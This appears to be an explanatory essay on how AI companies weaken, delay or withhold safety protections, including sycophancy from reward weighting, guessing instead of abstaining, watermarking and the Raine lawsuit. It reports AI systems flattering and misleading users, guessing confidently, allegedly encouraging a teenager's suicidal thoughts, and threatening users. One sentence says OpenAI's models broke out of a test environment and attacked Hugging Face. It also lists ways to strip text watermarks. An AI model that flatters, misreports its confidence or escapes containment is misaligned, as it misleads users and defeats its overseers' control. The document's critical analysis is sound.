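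Software engineers outside the large technology companies reported similar limits. David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 across five continents for *It's about power* (2023). Even engineers with considerable influence often could not resolve their ethical concerns, partly because they feared for their jobs or immigration status.

All three studies relied mainly on people who had tried to change something or had concerns about their work. The managers who refused might have described some of the same proposals as vague, ineffective or too expensive. The studies are therefore better evidence of how refusals happen than of how often refusals are mistaken.

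### OpenAI's safety teams

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and OpenAI in which a company dissolves a troublesome safety team in a reorganisation and declares its work everyone's responsibility. One of the clearest cases at OpenAI is the Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

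OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Its safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle different risks, so they disagree mostly about whether those teams still count as one.

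Combining research and safety lets one leader order a fix without negotiating with another department, and it involves the researchers who build a model and know its weaknesses best. But the multitask model suggests that if the company rewards that leader mainly for releasing capable models on time, safety work will probably suffer, and there may be no separate team to object.

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to object that the company was not doing enough about security. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that executives told the employees tests had to move as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time. The employees could not stop the tests. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

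Advocates of a safety feature may also hold back before anyone refuses it. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at MIT to study how ChatGPT affected users' well-being, partly by surveying more than 4,000 people. The researchers considered having ChatGPT encourage people to take breaks, but were unsure how hard to push the product team, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Some colleagues doubted the quality of the study, and the idea lapsed for months.

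In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Balesni had been seeking an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The letter gives one side of a personnel dispute and does not establish that OpenAI fired the three for their views on safety. But informal support from executives evidently did not protect their jobs, and colleagues who do similar work may now be more cautious.

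A safety feature also needs enough people to run it. Khaleej Times' reprint of the same investigation reports that in 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking in ChatGPT conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the "tiny group" OpenAI assigned to search millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

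Privacy is one reason to keep such a team small. OpenAI has said that it plans to detect safety problems automatically and pass only the most serious, such as threats to someone's life, to a "small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". But the team still has to be large enough to handle the cases it receives. Suppose software flags 10,000 conversations a day and ten reviewers can each read 200. The backlog then grows by 8,000 conversations a day. If the company flagged only the 2,000 that look most urgent, the reviewers could keep up, but nobody would read the rest, some of which will be real emergencies.

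### Rasmussen's account of eroding safety margins

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described this kind of gradual loss in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation as free to work in many ways within three limits. Beyond the first it loses too much money, beyond the second its staff have too much work, and beyond the third it has an accident. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, which tends to move the organisation away from the first two limits and towards the third.

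People may not notice the movement, because well-designed systems have several layers of protection. If one fails, the others usually prevent an accident, so a shortcut appears safe. Rasmussen's examples included the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, timetable and the work of its crew, and each decision could seem reasonable to someone who did not see the others.

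The overloaded chat reviewers fit this account well. Raising the threshold for flagged conversations saves work immediately, and on most days nothing terrible happens. The broken timer in the hypothetical video app fits too, since nobody decided to remove the reminder. Rasmussen thought campaigns urging people to be careful would have to be renewed constantly, and preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near those limits. For the reviewers, this could mean a daily count of urgent conversations that nobody had read within an hour.

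His account does not explain Sparing Sharing. Zuckerberg weakened that feature in a single meeting after hearing both sides, and the objections were about fairness and politics, not cost or workload. The account also does not explain features that never shipped, because a company can't gradually lose a safety margin it never had. It applies less well to harms that are hard to see, too. Investigators could establish why the ferry capsized, but Facebook could become more divisive for years while its employees disagreed about whether the site was causing the division.

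## What chat assistants are trained and tested to maximise

Sparing Sharing became weaker because Mark Zuckerberg ordered it, but a chat assistant can lose a protection without any such order. Candour, for example, is a habit that a model picks up in training rather than a component that somebody can switch off, and it lasts only as long as the training rewards it. If developers add a reward for something users enjoy, the candour may fade even though all the original safety training remains. Reviewers won't catch the loss before launch unless one of their tests measures candour.

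### How a new reward can outweigh an old one

The simplest form of RLHF uses one reward model. Companies now usually combine several signals into a weighted sum,

*R* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + …

where each *s* is an answer's score on one signal and each *w* is the weight the developers give that signal.

Suppose a user asks whether to spend her savings on opening a café in a small town that already has nine. A candid answer points out the risk, and a flattering one praises her courage. The primary signal, with a weight of 1, scores answers for being correct and helpful. It gives the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.50. The developers then try adding two signals, each with a weight of 0.5. The first predicts whether users will click the thumbs-up button, and gives the candid answer 0.40 and the flattering one 0.80. The second rewards answers that use what the assistant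 remembers about the user, and gives the candid answer 0.30 and the flattering one 0.60.

| Reward used in training (invented figures) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | How often the assistant flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| Primary signal and approval | 1.00 | 0.90 | 12% |
| Primary signal and memory | 0.95 | 0.80 | 5% |
| All three | 1.15 | 1.20 | 73% |

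The last column follows from the training objective described earlier, *r* − *βD*, with *R* as the reward *r*. If *D* is the usual measure of difference between two models (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by *e* raised to the power (*R*_flattering − *R*_candid)/*β*. The table assumes that the two answers start out equally likely and that *β* is 0.05. Because the reward difference is in the exponent, a small change in reward can greatly change behaviour.

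A team that tested either addition alone might accept it, since the assistant would still be candid at least 88% of the time. With both additions, the assistant flatters in nearly three-quarters of its answers. But the primary signal still has a weight of 1, so anyone who checked would find that the company had kept it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version was strikingly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

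OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

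The company called this an early assessment. It has not published the weights or the results of training with each change left out, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The signal also had a legitimate use, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and other subjects generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch concentrated on harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related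 problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The only warning came from OpenAI's experienced testers, who spend time talking to each new model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

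OpenAI says the testers were mostly worried about tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The New York Times investigation of ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality suggests that the company had a clearer warning. Employees told the paper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to it every day. If so, the measure of engagement that had led Facebook to abandon safety features also gave OpenAI a reason to release a model without one.

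OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results were good and the only evidence against the model was testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned trials with volunteers for some updates, and said it would publish known limitations even for small updates. The promise to act on impressions is probably the most important of these changes, because a new test can catch only a problem that somebody has already thought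 of. It is also the easiest to neglect, since executives must still decide how much weight to give a tester's unease when the test results are good.

### What newer studies of sycophancy measure

Milder sycophancy is common in other companies' models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone.

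The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on such ratings would reward flattery, and an A/B test that counted return visits would probably favour it too.

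These experiments measured people's intentions shortly after a conversation, so they can't show what happens over months. That matters because one remedy OpenAI proposed was giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could work if people come to regret flattering advice, but someone who never hears the other side of a quarrel may stay satisfied indefinitely.

Making the assistant sound less gushing may not help much either, since a polite, neutral answer that sides with the user can evidently do as much harm as an enthusiastic one. According to Fortune (2026), co-author Cinoo Lee said that the researchers had varied the tone of the answers while keeping the content the same, and that tone did not affect the results.

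Personal information makes sycophancy harder to measure. OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a study of nine leading models, distinguished emotional validation from agreement with the user's beliefs. Personal details generally made the models more validating, but their effect on how independently the models judged a question depended on the model's role. A single sycophancy score could therefore hide a change in either validation or agreement.

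Most existing tests measure open agreement with false claims a researcher can check, such as a wrong date or sum. Fewer measure sycophancy through framing, omission or tone. An assistant that praised the café plan without mentioning the other nine cafés would pass most tests of open agreement.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Training can weaken a model's habit of disagreeing with users. It can also weaken abstention, the ability to say "I don't know" when the model can't answer reliably. A chat assistant that doesn't abstain may invent a legal case or a drug dose and state it as confidently as a correct answer.

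In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Pretraining is part of the explanation. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers could still train the finished assistant to decline to answer rather than state a false date.

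Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that standard tests discourage such training. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a blank. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* if it answers and 0 if it doesn't, so guessing always scores better on average. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

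Counting only correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, can rank a less trustworthy model higher. Suppose two models know the same 60 answers on a 100-question test, and their best guess on each of the other 40 has a 20% chance of being right. One model abstains on all 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and, on average, gets 8 right and 32 wrong, for a score of 68.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the order. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The expected score from answering is then

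*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. So answering beats a blank only when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −220 |

(The paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

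Researchers had already built tests specifically for false answers, some of which penalise them. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help, because developers compete mainly on the well-known tests. They examined ten of these and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading instructions could still favour a passable answer containing a falsehood over an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore want the organisers of the main tests to change their scoring and to state in each question how confident a model should be before it answers. Until they do, a developer that trains its model to abstain will lose places on the leaderboards.

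Abstaining also has a downside, because the cautious model in the example above withholds eight answers that would have been right. A programmer who can run code in seconds may prefer a guess, while a patient asking about a dose would not. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They also note that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question.

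A developer can change its own training without waiting for the tests to change. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and a blank scores *a*, answering has the higher expected score only when the probability of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. With *a* at 0.3, the model should answer when it is more than 65% confident. With *a* at 0.9, it should answer only when it is more than 95% confident, and users might soon give up on it.

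A model that sometimes abstains may not do so at the right level of confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which studies how open models respond to stated scoring rules, makes this distinction in its title. A model might say "I don't know" to the same questions whether a mistake loses one point or nine, in which case changing the penalty in its instructions would have little effect.

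### Calibration and guessing rates

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Pretraining tends to make a model's probabilities match how often it is right, as a by-product. The model's penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the first of two possible continuations is right 70% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives it 95% has an average penalty of 0.93, because the penalty is very large when the other continuation is right. Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't have this effect, because confident and hesitant mistakes get the same score.

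OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that later training could damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. After further training, which included RLHF, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074 on a standard measure. The training was meant to make the model more useful and safer, and there is no sign that anyone wanted to worsen its calibration. This is one result for a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

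Recent tests suggest that developers can avoid much of the guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test adds a point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged if the model abstains, which matches Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a threshold of 50%. The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, though "guessing rate" describes it better. In the example of the two models, the rate would be 0% for the cautious one and 100% for the other.

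| Model, autumn 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Command A+ (Cohere) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |

The first three rates were the lowest Artificial Analysis had measured on this version of the test. The Claude figure comes from the firm's October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and the GPT-6.2 Astra figure from its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra were both running at maximum effort.

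All five come from companies that compete for many of the same customers, so building a commercial assistant doesn't make a high guessing rate unavoidable. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain a high rate either. Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Opus had a net score of 48 and Carbon had 54. Combined with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Opus answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

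The ranking of companies can change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led because of its low guessing rate, while OpenAI's and xAI's models did well mainly because they answered more questions correctly. Even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, scores were far higher, although Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions, and Google's models had the two lowest guessing rates. The test does not show how Google achieved this. OpenAI had not yet trained its models to stop guessing, although its researchers had helped explain why models guess.

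### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

In the GPT-4o update and the loss of calibration, training for something else weakened a safety property as a side effect. A lawsuit over a teenager's death alleges that OpenAI also deliberately loosened a protection in its instructions for conversations about self-harm.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. According to an encyclopedia article on *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from talking to them.

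In an amended complaint that October, the family alleged that OpenAI had weakened its guidance twice. Its 2022 guidelines had told the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI instructed the model in May 2024 not to change or quit such a conversation, then in February 2025 took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model to take care in risky situations instead. The family argues that these changes put engagement ahead of safety.

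The wording alone doesn't prove that the change made ChatGPT more dangerous. A person in crisis may feel rejected if a chatbot ends the conversation, and OpenAI's published guidance in 2024 also told the model to encourage people to seek support and to offer crisis resources. The effect on safety depends on how the model behaved after the change, especially over weeks of conversation.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports the family's claim that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for conversations about self-harm. The comparison is imperfect, because refusing a request for song lyrics does little harm, while ending a conversation about self-harm may do more. But a company can block a dangerous answer and still let the conversation continue.

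On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. That would be another unintended loss, and single-question tests would miss it.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It said in its answer in court that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, the model repeatedly followed one part of its guidance, but other answers in the same conversations could still have harmed him.

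On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined the case with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported joining the cases, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. The lawyers who requested it alleged that ChatGPT's design fostered dependency, partly through "heightened sycophancy" and a memory that stored intimate details.

In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of lawsuits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published the same day, described families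 still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

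## Competitors and release dates

A developer whose model answers "I don't know" drops on a leaderboard only because rival models keep guessing. If every developer trained its models to abstain, the ranking might hardly change. Similarly, a company could add many protections without falling behind if its rivals added them too, but it expects to lose users by going first. A company that never wanted the protections can use the same argument as an excuse.

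### The two-company game

Suppose companies A and B sell similar chat assistants, and each can add the same protection. The table shows what each would gain or lose, in millions of dollars a month, compared with neither adding it. A's result comes first.

| Invented payoffs | B adds it | B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| A adds it | 3, 3 | −4, 2 |
| A leaves it out | 2, −4 | 0, 0 |

Both companies do best if both add the protection, perhaps because people trust chatbots more after fewer scandals, but a company that adds it alone loses users to the other. If A thinks B will add it with probability *q*, adding it is worth 3*q* − 4(1 − *q*) to A, and leaving it out is worth 2*q*. Adding it is better only when *q* is above 0.8. So two companies that both want the protection may wait for each other indefinitely, because neither is 80% sure the other will add it. Game theorists call this coordination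 problem a stag hunt, and a credible agreement to start on the same day can solve it.

An agreement is less useful if a company earns more by taking a rival's users than by cooperating. If the 2s in the table were 5s, each company would earn more by leaving the protection out, whatever the other did, so each would gain by breaking a promise to add it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it usually requires an outside authority. A fine of more than $4 million a month for leaving the protection out would make adding it the better choice in every case.

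Competition is merely an excuse if the company would be worse off even when every company had the protection. If the 3s were −1s, A would also oppose a law that bound both companies. Outsiders can't see these payoffs, but they can see whether a company supports such a law and whether it adds the protection after its rivals do.

A company that delays a release by three months for more testing loses little if its rival also waits, but it may lose the market if the rival launches next week.

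### How a text watermark works

One of the best-documented cases is a text watermark that OpenAI built and held back for years. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company check whether its model probably wrote a passage. It is meant to make deception harder, for example when students hand in generated essays as their own.

A chat assistant writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In a simple scheme, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a new division for every token. The model leans slightly towards green. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a passage of *n* tokens contains *g* green ones, the detector calculates

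*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that of ordinary text. A passage of 200 tokens with 130 green ones has a *z* of 4.2, which ordinary text would reach about once in 90,000 passages. With 50 tokens and the same 65% share of green, *z* is only 2.1, which happens by chance about once in 60.

Changing a word weakens the signal beyond that word, because it also changes the division for the words after it. If each division depends on the previous four tokens and somebody replaces a random quarter of the 200-token passage, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tokens still carry the signal, and the expected number of green ones falls from 130 to 107. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human passages would catch about 98% of the unedited passages but only 9% of the edited ones.

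Favouring green words slightly changes how the model writes. In autumn 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised a scheme that avoids this. It gives every candidate word a secret number *r* between 0 and 1 and chooses the word with the highest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose their probabilities are 60% and 40%, and their secret numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The scores are 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Over many sentences it would still choose "overcast" 60% of the time, but the chosen words tend to have high secret numbers, which the detector can measure. The watermark has no effect when only one continuation is plausible, as after "2 + 2 =".

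### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the watermarking scheme, but OpenAI's leaders decided against deploying it. According to Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, they worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and switch to an assistant without one. The Wall Street Journal revealed the prototype in August 2024. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reported that internal documents described it as "99.9% effective", though this figure presumably applied to fairly long, unedited passages.

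The documents also described two surveys from April 2023 (the Journal, quoted in Willison, 2024). In one, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users thought technology to detect cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

Some accounts of the survey leave out the rival. TechSpot, which thought the 30% figure was probably OpenAI's main reason for withholding the watermark, reported only that these users would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks. Without the rival, readers can't tell whether the figure reflects a coordination problem or plain dislike of the feature. To separate the two, OpenAI would also have needed to ask how many people would use ChatGPT less if every assistant had a watermark. If it did ask, the answer is not public. The 30% figure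 also doesn't show how much less these people would use ChatGPT. If each of them cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by 3%.

OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The watermark survived light paraphrasing, but people could remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between all the words and then deleting it, which OpenAI called "trivial" for bad actors. The watermark could also stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Even a low error rate would produce many false positives across a huge volume of text.

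The last objection is the strongest. If the detector flags 1% of human-written essays, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would wrongly suspect 100 students. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest essays but miss more generated text. The objection about second-language writers depends more on how readers use the result. The detector isn't especially likely to mistake these writers' own prose for ChatGPT's, but it could reveal that they had help, and a teacher might treat help with grammar as cheating.

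Watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing, though a student in a hurry may not bother to paraphrase. Willison pointed out that a determined cheat can more easily use an assistant without a watermark. If a rival refuses to watermark its text, OpenAI therefore loses users and its own watermark becomes less useful.

### SynthID-Text and the marking rules

Google went first anyway. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), it built a watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million responses, some with the watermark and some without. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that Google was still the only one with a text watermark in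 use.

Google's experience suggests that a company can add a watermark without disaster even if its competitors don't. But Google heavily restricted access to the detector, so Gemini's users had little reason to fear being caught. Aaronson says the restriction made the watermark of limited use to academics, who had been begging him for a way to check students' work.

European law then changed providers' incentives. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video, according to Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that providers had until 2 December to bring older models into line. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover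 for violations. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but exempts text. The exemption disappointed Aaronson, who had hoped the state would solve the "collective-action problem".

Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would watermark text worldwide. It said it was going beyond Europe because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region, so it may narrow the policy later. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, but there are no public figures on how many did. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

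OpenAI followed on 5 October, saying in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. ChatGPT's text stays unmarked elsewhere. For businesses that build on OpenAI's models, the watermark is off by default, but they can switch it on. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

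OpenAI's own tests support some of its earlier doubts. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. Results were also substantially worse for mathematics, since there are fewer ways to word a proof.

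Two of OpenAI's largest rivals now watermark text worldwide, but OpenAI still does so by default only where the law requires it. Fear of being the only company to watermark text can't fully explain this, although users who object could still switch to one of the many open models that anyone can run without a watermark. OpenAI doesn't limit its image and audio watermarks to Europe, and anyone can check a file with its public tool, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI says it treats text differently because text is much easier to rewrite. People are probably also more likely to present ChatGPT's text as their own work than its pictures, so a text watermark would probably drive away more users.

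### LaMDA, Sparrow and Character.AI

Google was more cautious about releasing a chatbot at all. Its engineers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had helped build LaMDA, a conversational model that Google showed publicly in 2021. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's protections. The system generated several possible answers, discarded any that a classifier scored as unsafe, and chose the best of the rest. It could also look up facts with a search tool.

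De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to let the public try the technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives refused, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Google also had commercial reasons to wait. It had a reputation for accurate search results to protect, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could reduce the number of searches that carried ads.

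DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, had a prototype called Sparrow. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained it with human feedback to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person. Raters checked each rule separately, so the training signal identified which one Sparrow had broken. Sparrow could also search the web and show the evidence for its answers. Raters judged its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. When people tried to trick it into breaking a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

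OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, without web search or citations. In January 2023 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Time that the company was considering a private trial of Sparrow that year. Sparrow never became a public product. Showing sources later became common in chat assistants, and companies had a commercial reason to adopt it because it also makes an assistant more useful.

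After ChatGPT's success, Google had more to lose by waiting, and in March 2023 it opened its chatbot Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, to the public. The New York Times reported that two Google reviewers had recommended against the release because the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and that their director, Jen Gennai, had changed their report to play down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the report. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Bard went ahead, because Bard was an experiment.

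By then De Freitas and Shazeer had left Google. They founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022, letting people talk to invented characters. Google had refused to release LaMDA, but its developers were able to build something similar at a start-up with far less reputation to lose.

Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google in 2024 as part of a licensing deal. Many of Character.AI's users were teenagers, and that same year Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of Character.AI's characters. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, and both companies agreed to settle with several families in January 2026. Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December, the company said that a buyer had won its platform at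 auction, subject to court approval.

LaMDA's protections might not have prevented the harm, because its classifier assessed each answer separately, whereas the lawsuits concerned relationships that developed over months. But Google had at least judged the technology unready, and that judgement did not bind other companies.

### Bing's conversation limits

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. The chatbot soon threatened some users, and during a long conversation it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

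On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and an answer, with at most 50 turns a day. It said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and that most people found what they wanted within five turns. Four days later it raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, saying that users wanted longer chats back. By June the limits were 30 and 300.

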